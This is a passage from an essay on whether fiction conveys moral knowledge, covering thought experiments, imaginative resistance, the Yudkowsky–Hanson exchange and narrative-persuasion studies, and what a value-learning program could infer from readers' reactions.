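Carroll has another argument, which does not depend on novelists being experts. In a famous thought experiment, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people judge that pushing him would be wrong, and they don't ask for evidence that the event happened. Their judgment is a conditional: if a situation has these features, then this act is wrong. The conditional can be true even if no such situation has ever occurred, and anyone who later met a real case with the same features could use it.

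Carroll concludes that if thought experiments can give philosophers knowledge, literature should be able to do so too. Catherine Elgin, an American philosopher, compares fiction to a laboratory, where an experimenter shuts out interference so that one feature of the world stands out. Her comparison is the best answer to the complaint that invented events cannot be evidence. Although invention makes a story unreliable as a record of what happened, a verdict on the story can still be sound because it doesn't depend on the events being real.

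To apply the verdict outside the story, however, we have to know that the real case resembles the invented one in the relevant ways. Jones gives the example of *Black Beauty*, whose horses think like people. It is probably wrong to own such horses, but it doesn't follow that owning real ones is wrong. The 1964 film *Fail Safe* shows American bombers attacking the Soviet Union by accident. Currie and colleagues note that a story like this could give viewers good reason to fear such an accident if its safeguards worked like the real ones. The film portrayed them inaccurately. A viewer might still judge correctly what the president should do after such an attack, but could not learn from the film how likely the attack was.

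Jones thinks Carroll's argument needs even more. To learn about our world by inspecting an imaginary one, readers would have to discover something true in all possible worlds, and many philosophers doubt that anyone can do that by consulting intuitions. Currie and colleagues set a lower standard, saying that a thought experiment need only give us some reason to take a claim seriously. That seems fair, since few people would demand proof from an ordinary moral argument.

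Novels are also much less tidy than thought experiments such as the footbridge case. A good thought experiment poses one precise problem in a paragraph, while a novel can have subplots, charming villains and surprises that may continue over weeks of reading. Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, suggests that we can understand what each form teaches by looking at how it fails. One obvious way novels can fail is through the sympathy they create. Dickens, for example, would have told us whether the large man is kind to his mother, a detail that the footbridge case omits.

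### Telling the story again

When people judge an act in a story, they may be responding to the act itself or to how the author arranged the story. Retelling the story with a different arrangement is one way to find out which.

In Henrik Ibsen's play *An Enemy of the People* (1882), Dr Stockmann discovers that the water in his town's new baths is contaminated. His brother, the mayor, wants to keep the discovery quiet because the town depends on income from visitors to the baths, and the townspeople turn against the doctor. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson, whom Currie and colleagues quote, says Ibsen would not have written the play this way unless he meant to warn against majority thinking and the herd instinct.

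In *An Enemy of the People*, Ibsen made Dr. Stockmann right about the water. If the laboratory had mixed up the samples, we would still think the doctor should have reported what he honestly found. But the general lesson that we should trust the lone dissenter over the crowd would fail, because a lone doctor can also be a crank who frightens people away from a safe vaccine. Ibsen also chose whose perspective we follow. If a widow who had borrowed money to open a boarding house told the story, the townspeople would look less like an unthinking crowd, though the water would be just as dirty. Ibsen limited the options too. A third brother might have proposed closing the baths and sharing the losses, and then both Stockmann brothers would look stubborn.

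A verdict can have value even if it changes in a retelling. When the third brother speaks up, we learn something relevant that makes it reasonable to judge the other two differently. Our original verdict may have been correct about a case with fewer options. When the only change is a nicer narrator or better prose, a different verdict suggests that we were responding to how the story was told. Deciding which changes are relevant takes moral judgment, so the test cannot replace moral theory, but it can catch many errors caused by features that everyone agrees are irrelevant.

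Philosophers often change the details of a case to see whether the verdict changes. In the trolley problem, for example, they replace the push with a lever, or the stranger with a relative. Novelists rarely publish the same story twice, but they can build some variation into one book. In *Great Expectations*, Joe Gargery, Miss Havisham and Magwitch all take charge of a child's future, but they differ in whether they want anything in return. Carroll argues that readers sharpen their idea of a virtue by comparing characters like this. But the novelist still controls the comparison, and Dickens writes Joe to be likable.

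Even judgments about short cases can be unreliable. Jones cites experiments in which people's verdicts on philosophical vignettes varied with the order of the cases, the participants' native language and the font size, none of which affects whether an act is right. The effect of order is especially worrying for fiction because a novelist decides what readers learn first.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

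In early 2009 Yudkowsky, who had warned against generalising from fictional evidence, published a story called *Three Worlds Collide*. In it, humans meet one alien species that eats its own children and another, the Superhappies, that wants to abolish suffering for everyone, including humans. In one ending the Superhappies get their way, and in the other the human crew keeps them out by destroying a star, which kills fifteen billion people.

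One reader noticed that he agreed with Yudkowsky more after finishing the story and thought this was "a sign of manipulation and not of rationality". Robin Hanson, an economist who then blogged alongside Yudkowsky, had similar doubts. Hanson (2009) argued that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order. Yudkowsky had presumably chosen dilemmas that led towards his own views, as every other author does. Hanson asked why readers should expect Yudkowsky's moral beliefs to be better than other authors', and said he would rather read philosophers who argue explicitly.

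His objection is about likelihood ratios. Suppose a talented novelist with a good cause wins over 60% of readers and an equally talented novelist with a bad cause wins over 50%. When a novel wins a reader over, the likelihood ratio in favour of its cause being good is only 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. If talent works equally well for either side, the ratio is 1 and her change of heart is no evidence that the cause is good.

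Yudkowsky (2009), in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, replied that a story can be a valid moral argument, and gave *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as an example. Harriet Beecher Stowe made her readers feel what it was like for a mother to be sold away from her child. Yudkowsky thinks that the capacity to feel this is part of human morality, so a reader who turns against slavery after feeling it has not been tricked. He accepts that the argument depends on the fact that slaves had feelings, without which the novel would have been "a lie in a deeper sense than being fictional".

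He also claimed that stories are harder to abuse than abstract arguments. Anyone can assert that slavery is good for the slave, but it is difficult to write a believable story in which it is. If he is right, the ratio is above 1, because false causes make worse novels. But proslavery novels give reason to doubt this. In 1852, the year Stowe's novel came out as a book, Mary Henderson Eastman published *Aunt Phillis's Cabin*, about contented slaves and kind masters. Other defenders of slavery wrote similar novels, and many readers found them believable.

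Retelling each story with different slave owners distinguishes the two novels better than asking whether they are believable. Stowe varies the owners within *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Tom's first master is decent but sells him to pay a debt, his second is kind but dies before freeing him, and his third has him beaten to death. Slavery puts Tom at risk under all three, so the novel's case against it does not depend on one man's cruelty. *Aunt Phillis's Cabin* defends slavery through masters who stay kind and solvent, and its case fails once someone retells the story with masters who don't.

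Other stories pass only in part. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, writing as Yvain, imagined a novel about a girl who leaves a happy childhood for a sweatshop and dies there of her injuries. It would be as moving as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and readers would want to ban sweatshops. If the novel also described what her family would live on without the factory, readers would probably still condemn her bosses but might be less sure about the ban. The novel is decent evidence about how people judge an employer who lets a child die to save money, but poor evidence about a policy that affects thousands of families the author left out.

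Fiction gives a great advantage to whichever side of a moral dilemma has fewer people with more at stake. Yudkowsky had run into this problem earlier, in an online argument about whether it is worse to torture one person or to put a dust speck in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Stuart Armstrong, who later proved the result about behaviour and preferences with Mindermann, posted a short story about the person facing torture. Yudkowsky answered that the fair response would be an equally vivid story for every speck. He tried to send a message that repeated "DUST SPECK" for about a thousand lines, but the mailing software blocked it.

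Yudkowsky's last argument was that stories bring readers closer to the concrete way people think about choices in front of them, which makes their reactions harder to distort. Hanson's post *Beware Detached Detail* disputes this, arguing that fiction lets us enjoy vivid detail without having to make a decision. A film can convince a viewer that he would have fought the Nazis, a belief he will never have to test. Films about helping a poor neighbour are rarer, he says, because viewers may well have such a neighbour. If Hanson is right, reactions to fiction are better evidence of the values people like to think they have than of the ones they act on.

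Although Yudkowsky led readers of *Three Worlds Collide* toward a different conclusion, several preferred the Superhappies' offer, and one said the story had pushed him further in that direction. Authors evidently have less control over their readers than Hanson feared. But a learner that inferred the readers' values from the ending would have been wrong about these readers.

### What a learner could take from this

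These arguments give a value-learning program very little help with moral truth. Even if readers everywhere condemned an act however the story was told, inferring that the act was wrong would require assuming that settled human judgments are usually correct. Yet people capable of sympathy accepted slavery for thousands of years. Some novelists who disagreed with their contemporaries were right, but the program would need some other way to distinguish them from novelists whose views were merely unusual.

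The argument from thought experiments supports using stories to learn what people feel and approve of, but only if the stories are accompanied by readers' verdicts. In a thought experiment, the evidence is the verdict people give on the story, and a novel alone doesn't include this. A program that read *The Golden Bowl* would also need verdicts from many readers, ideally including some who had read the story from Charlotte's side. Where a novel conveys what an experience is like, as Stowe's does, the program could compare it with accounts by people who lived through the experience.

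Skill in moral perception is the hardest to assess. Currie and colleagues remark that we can test whether an apprentice plumber can mend a pipe, but that nobody has a comparable test for what novels teach. Experiments on whether fiction makes people better at working out what others think and feel have had mixed results. Nussbaum thinks reading is valuable because readers exercise their own moral emotions, but a program might not have any. It could still become very good at noticing what James's characters notice, such as which remark would humiliate Charlotte, without caring whether anyone made it.

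## Imaginative resistance: when readers reject a story's moral claims

Readers sometimes reject a story's moral claim even though they accept everything else in the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. If readers reject the claim because it conflicts with values they hold outside the story, a value learner could infer those values from what they reject.

David Hume described the reaction in 1757. He could not enjoy a poem that described vicious behaviour without any sign of disapproval. "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments," he wrote. He did not mind old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own meals, and he forgave poets their mistaken ideas about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, the modern debate began in 1994, when Richard Moran named the phenomenon.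 Moran imagined a version of *Macbeth* in which Macbeth still murders Duncan, but the only unfortunate thing about the murder is that it spoils Macbeth's sleep.

The best-known example is a sentence in the philosopher Kendall Walton's *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), whose narrator says that Giselda "did the right thing" in killing her baby because "after all, it was a girl". Readers accept that Giselda exists and that she killed her baby, but they don't accept that she was right. This is odd, because authors can normally make something true in a story just by writing it, such as that a dragon lives under the hill. The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler observes that readers of the Giselda sentence suddenly notice the narrator as a separate person with opinions, and want to answer, "That's what you think."

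### Four puzzles in one story

*Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* (Weatherson, 2004) gives a longer example. Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig decides that they are causing the traffic jam, takes out a gun and shoots them. Other drivers run over the bodies, and traffic returns to nearly its normal speed. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because Jack and Jill should have argued somewhere out of the way.

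Weatherson finds four puzzles in that conclusion:

- why the author cannot make it true in the story that Craig was right;
- why readers have trouble imagining that he was;
- why the sentence feels jarring when the one about the shooting does not;
- whether the sentence makes the story worse, and why.

What a reader imagines can differ from what the reader accepts as true in a story. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, illustrate this with Oedipus. Someone who looks up the plot can accept that Oedipus discovers he has married his mother without imagining it. Someone reading the play may imagine what would have happened if he had never found out, while knowing that this is not part of the story.

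A work's morals and its quality are harder to separate. Walton's example is *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's film celebrating the Nazi Party. Perhaps the film is beautiful even if disgust keeps viewers from noticing. A learner that used film reviews as evidence of values would have the same difficulty, since a reviewer who hated a film's politics may complain about its pacing.

### Whether readers can't or won't

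Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable to accept such claims or unwilling to. Hume suggests both when he writes "I cannot" and "nor is it proper I should".

Walton thinks readers who reject a story's moral claims are unable to imagine that those claims are true. Moral facts depend on other facts, and an act is wrong because of what it does and to whom. Authors can invent any acts they like, but readers cannot make sense of a world in which the same act, with the same features, stops being wrong. Walton finds similar resistance with humour. If a story describes a feeble knock-knock joke as hilarious, readers conclude that the narrator has a poor sense of humour.

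Weatherson extends the idea beyond values. Many claims are true only because of more basic facts. For instance, something counts as a television because of what it can do. He invents a version of *Don Quixote* in which the hero's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is exactly like an ordinary knife. This claim isn't moral, but readers still can't accept it, because nothing about the knife could make it a television. In the same way, nothing about a traffic delay could make Craig right to shoot two people.

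Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin offer a psychological explanation instead. On their account, people use one system of moral judgment for real and imagined events. Readers can try to imagine that Giselda was right, but they judge the killing as they would a real one, and that judgment cancels the attempt. Gregory Currie suggested in 2002 that the difficulty lies in desire. To imagine that killing girls is good, readers would have to imagine wanting it, which is hard when they have no such desire to draw on.

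Gendler argued in 2000 that impossibility cannot explain imaginative resistance, because people can imagine impossible things. In her story *The Tower of Goldbach*, twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, and readers can imagine this by attending to one part of it at a time. She concluded that readers could also imagine that Giselda was right, but are unwilling to.

Gendler argues that people carry information in both directions between a story and the real world. They bring the local weather and the laws of physics to a realistic novel about doctors in San Francisco, and they may learn a symptom of Graves' disease from it. When a narrator praises Giselda, readers feel that the author wants them to see real girls in a certain way. They don't want to adopt that view, so they decline to imagine it. Imagining a dragon under a hill doesn't risk changing how they see the real world.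 Gendler later gave desire a smaller part in this account and put more weight on the principles that determine what is true in a story.

A third group of philosophers denies that there is a special puzzle. In 2005 Kathleen Stock argued that readers cannot make sense of the Giselda sentence because it has no context. If girls in Giselda's town inevitably grew up in unspeakable slavery, we could see how killing her daughter might be right. Weatherson answers that a story this short carries an unspoken "that's all". The narrator's reason is that the baby was a girl, and Stock has replaced it with a different one. He seems right about Giselda, but Stock's example shows why a learner should be careful, because someone who rejects the bare sentence may not condemn the act in every circumstance.

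What a learner could infer from a refusal depends on which explanation is right. If Walton is right, a refusal shows what the reader thinks makes an act wrong. If Gendler is right, it shows which outlooks the reader wants to keep out of her own thinking, which is also a fact about her values. If Stock is right, it may only show that the reader couldn't think of a context in which the claim made sense.

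### Two versions of a sacrifice

Philosophers first discussed imaginative resistance by consulting their own reactions, but Liao and colleagues tested other people's. They gave 107 students at the University of Michigan a story in the style of a Greek myth, in which Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him forever. Larisa's mother appeals to Zeus, who declares the trick just. Students who personally disagreed with Zeus were less willing to accept that the trick was right in the story, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also found this harder to imagine (a correlation of 0.39).

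Thirty-three of the students also rated how familiar they were with Greek mythology. Those who knew it better accepted the verdict more readily and imagined it more easily, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.54. Liao and colleagues suggest that people who know the myths are more willing to accept that a god's command determines what is right. Alternatively, students who read myths may be more flexible readers in general.

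To test the effect of genre more directly, Liao and colleagues had 30 people read two versions of one plot online. The first was a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, in which a preacher announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and Mary reluctantly hands over her newborn daughter. The second was an Aztec creation myth, in which a high priest announces that the youngest girl must die to renew the sun, and Ixchel hands over her daughter. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the mother did the right thing "in the world of the story". The average was 3.03 for Mary and 4.17 for Ixchel.

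Participants gave similar ratings to the statement that each mother *believed* she was doing right, 5.60 for Mary and 5.93 for Ixchel. So they were not confusing a character's opinion with what was right in the story. Mark Phelan repeated the experiment in 2017 and again found that genre made a difference.

Genre weakened resistance in this experiment but did not remove it. The rating for Ixchel was barely above the neutral midpoint of 4, and individual answers varied widely. Readers may also have assumed different facts in the two versions. A reader of the myth may suppose that the sacrifice really will renew the sun, so that one death saves everybody, whereas a reader of the police story will probably think the preacher is deluded. Readers could then apply the same morality to both stories and reach different verdicts, so accepting what Ixchel did need not mean setting aside their own values.

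In a later essay, *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre*, Liao argues that real-world norms constrain the imagination by default and that genre conventions can loosen these constraints. This effect may not outlast the story. OnFiction (2025), a blog on the psychology of fiction, describes an experiment by Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes in which 221 people watched either science fiction or realistic television. Overall, the science fiction viewers showed no more moral imagination afterwards than the others.

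### Moral claims and merely odd ones

Readers might reject moral claims like the one about Giselda because the claims are strange, not because they are moral. *Impossible or Improbable* (Barnes and Black, 2016) compared three kinds of imaginary world: unlikely ones, such as one where woolly mammoths terrorise Las Vegas; contradictory ones, such as one where five and seven no longer make twelve; and ones where morality works differently. Participants found the morally different worlds harder to imagine than the unlikely ones but easier than the contradictory ones. When they had to choose, most called the morally different worlds improbable rather than impossible, but those who had given them the highest difficulty rating called them impossible. Perhaps some readers can't imagine such worlds, while others can but would rather not.

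A world where murder is fine may simply be stranger than one with mammoths in Las Vegas, so Kim, Kneer and Stuart (2019) measured strangeness separately in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*. They recruited 1,216 people online and analysed the answers of the 845 who met their criteria. Each participant read one short scenario with either an evaluative claim, about morals, humour or beauty, or a factual one. In the beauty scenario, the only surviving work of Picasso's greatest student is a canvas painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Some participants read that it was somewhat beautiful, and others that it was without doubt one of the most beautiful works ever made.

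Participants rated how unusual the claim was, how different a world in which it held would be from ours, and how surprised they would be to find it true. The researchers averaged these ratings into a "weirdness" score. They then calculated how much of the variation in participants' resistance this score explained, and how much more they could explain by adding whether the claim was evaluative or factual.

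| What participants judged | Variation explained by weirdness | Extra variation explained by type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true in the story | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| How difficult it is to imagine | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Whether it is possible to imagine | 24.2% | 2.6% |

Strange claims were hard to imagine whatever they were about. But people were much less willing to accept evaluative claims than factual ones as true in the story, even though they had rated the factual claims slightly weirder on average. A researcher who wants to learn about values should therefore ask readers whether Craig was right in the story. Asking how hard that was to imagine would mostly reveal what they found odd.

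Only one of the three evaluative scenarios was about morals, so the difference in the table is not specific to morals. Participants also answered the questions about weirdness first, which may have influenced their later answers.

### Readers who resist more than others

People differ a good deal in how much they resist. An essay also called *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance* describes how a group responds when a researcher explains the idea and mentions Giselda. Some people say they can imagine anything, and others say they don't even want to think about it.

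Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the Unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire to measure these differences, the Imaginative Resistance Scale. People answered its questions very consistently, with a reliability of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. In a second study, the scores helped predict how easily people could imagine scenarios meant to provoke resistance, even after the researchers controlled for gender, politics and three related measures. Kim and colleagues report that resistance in this research correlated with sensitivity to disgust and fear of moral contagion.

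A learner would have to allow for differences in how readily readers go along with stories. Two readers might think equally badly of infanticide while only one refuses to imagine a world where it is morally permissible. A refusal is more informative when it comes from someone who goes along with most stories.

Black and Barnes (2020), in *Morality and the Imagination*, asked each participant to invent and describe in writing a morally deviant world, a dystopian one and a fantastical one, and to explain any failure to do so. The dystopia was a useful comparison because its writer can fill it with cruelty and still think of it as cruelty, whereas in a morally deviant world the cruelty has to be right. Black and Barnes concluded that people's real moral beliefs interfere with imagining fictional content.

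### Inferring values from refusals

Kim and colleagues suggest that resistance could partly measure how central a commitment is to a person's outlook. Franzén gives a reason to expect this for values in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, where he argues that our actual feelings determine whether we accept an evaluative claim, even inside a story. If so, people who refuse to approve of Giselda are responding to her much as they would to a real mother.

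Rejecting a story's morality is nevertheless better evidence of a reader's values than accepting it. In an invented example, readers who condemn a practice reject a narrator's praise of it 80% of the time in a realistic novel but only 40% of the time in a myth. Readers who have nothing against the practice reject the praise 10% of the time in either, perhaps because it is clumsily written. If a reader rejects the praise, the likelihood ratio in favour of her condemning the practice is 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1) for the novel and 4 for the myth, which is still useful evidence.

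A reader who has nothing against the practice is 4.5 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.2) to accept the novel's praise of it as a reader who objects, but only 1.5 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.6) to accept the myth's. So a person who goes along with a myth about human sacrifice gives us very little evidence that she approves of it.

Acceptance of a moral claim can be nearly as uninformative in realistic fiction, because readers don't always stop to judge the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Bradford Skow. In Jean Craighead George's children's novel *My Side of the Mountain* (1959), fourteen-year-old Sam runs away from New York City to live in a hollow tree. His father turns up months later, is impressed, and goes home the next day without him. Skow didn't question this when he first read the book, but he thinks most readers who reflected on it would call it bad parenting.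 He argues that readers resist a moral judgment only when they are thinking about whether it is correct. If half of the novel's disapproving readers never considered the matter, they would reject the praise only 40% of the time, the same rate as the readers of the myth. A researcher could reduce this problem by asking readers directly about the father, but that would measure their considered opinion rather than their reaction to the book.

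Refusals can mislead a learner too. In *Imaginative Resistance without Conflict*, Anna Mahtani argues that people resist some claims without believing the opposite. If a character called Lucy does something morally ambiguous and the author announces that it was right, readers will object even if they have no settled opinion about what she did. A learner would be mistaken to infer that they think Lucy was wrong. To check, a researcher could give a second group of readers a version in which the author announces that Lucy was wrong. If both groups objected, they probably found the case unclear or disliked being told what to think.

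Resistance may also come from attitudes that readers would disown. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez compares "rough heroes", deeply immoral protagonists whom audiences support anyway, with women who behave as badly. Viewers side with Walter White, the drug manufacturer in *Breaking Bad*, but she thinks they either cannot feel the same allegiance to women such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl* or are given heroines who are less wicked. She blames sexist expectations about how women should behave. Her evidence consists of examples, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Villanelle, the assassin in *Killing Eve*, may be an exception. If she is right, a learner trained on these reactions would infer a norm about women that many of the same viewers would reject if they heard it stated.

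The strength of people's reactions may not match the strength of their values either. *Imagining Wrong*, by Sabo and Giner-Sorolla, reports five experiments on how people judge someone who does something wrong, watches it in a film or merely imagines it. In the first, 250 undergraduates judged nine such cases. A fictional setting softened people's condemnation of harm more than their condemnation of impurity, which covers abnormal acts involving the body. The researchers suggest that people see even imaginary impure acts as a sign of bad character. A learner that ranked values by how strongly people objected to violations of them in fiction would probably overestimate how much people care about purity compared with harm.

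Adam Green argued in 2024 that people resist positions their moral community treats as beyond discussion. If he is right, a reader's refusal to accept a story's moral claim is evidence of the community's norms at least as much as of what the reader cares about. Those norms may be local, and the experiments on genre and weirdness recruited their participants in the United States. The norms may also be wrong, and a reader in 1852 who believed slavery was just could have resisted *Uncle Tom's Cabin* for the same reason readers now resist the sentence about Giselda.

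A story doesn't include readers' refusals or their other reactions, so Walton's sentence on its own expresses approval of killing a baby girl. The refusals that survive in reviews come mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write. Fiction might contain indirect evidence of refusals, because writers who expect readers to object will avoid such sentences, and the philosopher Cain Todd remarks that such sentences are rare in genuine fiction. But narrators seldom state moral verdicts of any kind, so the lack of sentences approving of infanticide is weak evidence that readers would object to them.

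Resistance also helps readers recognise irony. When the narrator of *A Modest Proposal* recommends eating infants, readers refuse to agree and suspect that Swift doesn't agree either. A program could look for other clues, such as what Swift wrote elsewhere, but it could treat the recommendation itself as a sign of irony only if it had already learned that people think eating infants is wrong.

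## Experiments on readers and audiences

A reader who refuses to agree that Giselda was right relies on values she already held, but she may have got some of them from other stories. Psychologists have tested since the early 1990s whether stories change what people believe, approve of and do, and economists have looked for the same effects in whole towns and counties. A value learner that has drawn conclusions from novels would naturally check them against what readers think, but the check is partly circular if the novels helped to shape those readers' views.

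In most of this research, researchers randomly assign some people to read a story and others to read an unrelated story or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. The groups differ on average only in what they read, so a difference in their answers that is too large for chance must come from the story. Psychologists call this effect narrative persuasion, even when the storyteller did not intend to persuade anyone.

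### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied the effects of losing oneself in a story. They call this state transportation, after the psychologist Richard Gerrig's comparison of a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back somewhat changed. They measured it by having readers rate 15 statements, such as "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended", from 1 to 7, for a total score between 15 and 105.

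In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students at Ohio State University read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a college student's little sister to death at a shopping mall. The text comes from a doctor's book about how people die and contains no argument for any policy. The more absorbed half of the readers thought stabbings were more frequent than the less absorbed half did. They were also more willing to restrict the freedom of psychiatric patients, scoring 96 out of 120 against 87. The first difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and the second just missed it, but both were reliable when Green and Brock combined the results of three experiments with the same story.

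The absorbed readers may have had the same values as the others. Someone who thinks stabbings are common will want more supervision of patients than someone who thinks them rare, even if both care equally about safety and freedom. A value learner trained only on the opinions about patients could register a change in beliefs about risk as a change in values.

The comparison also has a weakness, because nobody assigned the students to be absorbed, and those who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the story more gripping. To check, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their opinions five to nine weeks before they read the story. The earlier opinions did not predict absorption, and the absorbed readers changed their opinions more. This rules out that explanation, but the absorbed readers may still be people who are easier to persuade in general.

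In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock therefore tried to control absorption. They used "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a boy and his dog starving on an ice floe. The boy makes a knife and thinks about killing the dog for food, but throws the knife away. The dog doesn't attack him either, and a pilot who sees the sun glint on the blade rescues them. Some students read the story normally. Others had to look for words too hard for a ten-year-old, which lowered their absorption from 64 to 59. Another 135 students read an unrelated story or none.

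Everyone then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale. The normal readers agreed with the story's outlook most (4.86), the word-hunters less (4.65), and those who had not read it least (4.50). The gap between the two groups of readers is about a third of a standard deviation. Word-hunting lowered absorption, but it also made people remember the story slightly less well. When Green and Brock adjusted for memory, the difference in beliefs remained statistically significant by one measure but not by another.

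This experiment comes closer than most to measuring values, because one of its statements was that people should lay down their lives for their best friend. But the same score included statements such as "A starving person may betray friends in order to obtain food", which is a prediction about conduct. A reader's score could have risen because she became more devoted to her friends or because she became more optimistic about how hungry people behave, and the published average doesn't distinguish the two.

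### Whether a fiction label protects readers

Green and Brock tested whether readers learn less from a story when they know that someone made it up. They gave some students "Murder at the Mall" as a report from an Ohio newspaper and others the same text as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told some students that it was a doctor's dream. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and hardly any to what they believed afterwards.

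However, about a third of the students in the first experiment could not say afterwards which kind of text they had read, although the label was in bold print. Most of those who got it wrong thought the story labelled as fiction was true, and the murder it described had in fact happened. Among students in the second experiment who remembered the label correctly, those who thought the story was true were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients.

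In the fourth experiment, students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading. Only 11 out of 165 later got the label wrong, and it still had no detectable effect. This is better evidence, but with about 80 readers under each label, the experiment would have missed a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation about three times in four. The safest conclusion is that calling a text fiction does not stop it from changing people's beliefs. It is still uncertain whether the label weakens the effect a little.

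### Claims that readers knew to be false

Stories can also shift beliefs that almost everyone holds. For their experiments, Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice wrote "The Kidnapping", a story about a staged kidnapping in which the characters also chat about unrelated subjects. In one version, a character says that brushing your teeth is bad for them, or that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and in another version the character makes a true remark instead.

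Prentice, Gerrig and Daniel Bailis reported in *What Readers Bring to the Processing of Fictional Texts* (1997) that students moved towards a story's false claims only when it was set at another university. When it was set at their own, they seemed to check what they read. This result would have supported the hope that readers use experience to correct novels. Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment three times, as exactly as they could, in *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (1999). Readers again accepted the false claims, but whether the story was set at their own university made no consistent difference.

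Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how long beliefs acquired from fiction last. They gave 58 people in Cologne an adapted version of the story "The Kidnapping", while 23 others read an extract from an unrelated novel. Half the participants answered questions immediately and the other half two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, the beliefs of people who had read a false claim in the story were further from the truth than those of the comparison group, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims had no reliable effect, presumably because readers already believed them.

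Appel and Richter call this growth a sleeper effect. They suggest that a reader at first discounts the claim about teeth because she remembers that it came from a story, but two weeks later remembers only the claim. They did not test this explanation, but they propose doing so by reminding people of the source before asking them.

The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, with 29 in each group. The gap between the effects of true and false claims widened by a statistically significant amount, but the rise from 0.34 to 0.61 is by itself small enough to be chance. The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger, since two weeks after a single reading the readers were clearly further from the truth than the comparison group.

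Later research mostly finds that the effects last but do not grow. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message on the same subject, such as a leaflet. The story's advantage was 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 an average of two months later. Both kinds of message therefore fade at about the same rate, and both may fade a good deal. Studies that follow the same audience over time nearly always find a decline.

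### Averages over many experiments

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. It found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 means that exposure to the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies. The comparison of fiction with true stories gave mixed results.

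*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), the largest and most recent analysis of this kind, combines 77 experiments on radio, television and film, with 24,380 participants in twelve countries. In the 63 experiments where the comparison group saw nothing or something unrelated, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. That would move a typical audience member from the middle of the comparison group to about its 59th percentile.

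| What researchers measured, or where | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.08 to 0.55 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.48 |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.41 |
| Importance given to an issue | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |
| Perceived norms | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.30 |
| All outcomes, in laboratories | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
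| All outcomes, in the field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, so if it includes zero, there may have been no effect. The last two rows matter most for judging what happens outside universities. People in a laboratory watch what the researcher puts in front of them, with nothing else to do. In everyday settings, the average effect was about a third as large and may have been zero. Over half of the studies measured outcomes only once, immediately after the story.

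Dramas designed to change people's minds had almost the same average effect as ordinary entertainment, 0.23 compared with 0.24. Researchers tested the two on different topics and in different places, so this doesn't prove that they are equally powerful. Still, it gives a learner no reason to assume that a commercial thriller has no effect on its audience's views just because it was made to sell tickets.

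It is less clear that stories persuade better than other messages. In the 14 experiments where Rahmani and colleagues could compare a story with a factual message containing the same information, the story did better on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.06 between the use of a story and persuasion. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Most of the evidence for large effects therefore comes from media other than the novel. Novels take longer to read than the short texts in these studies, and their readers choose them, but almost nobody has randomly assigned people to read a whole novel and then measured their values.

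Few of the studies measure values. Rahmani and colleagues remark in a note that the experiments offer few examples of stories that changed people's broad values, and that attitudes tend to shift only on the issues the story deals with. One programme in their collection was a sitcom meant to reduce prejudice against Muslims. A viewer who likes Muslims more after watching it may have learned something about them without coming to value tolerance any more than before.

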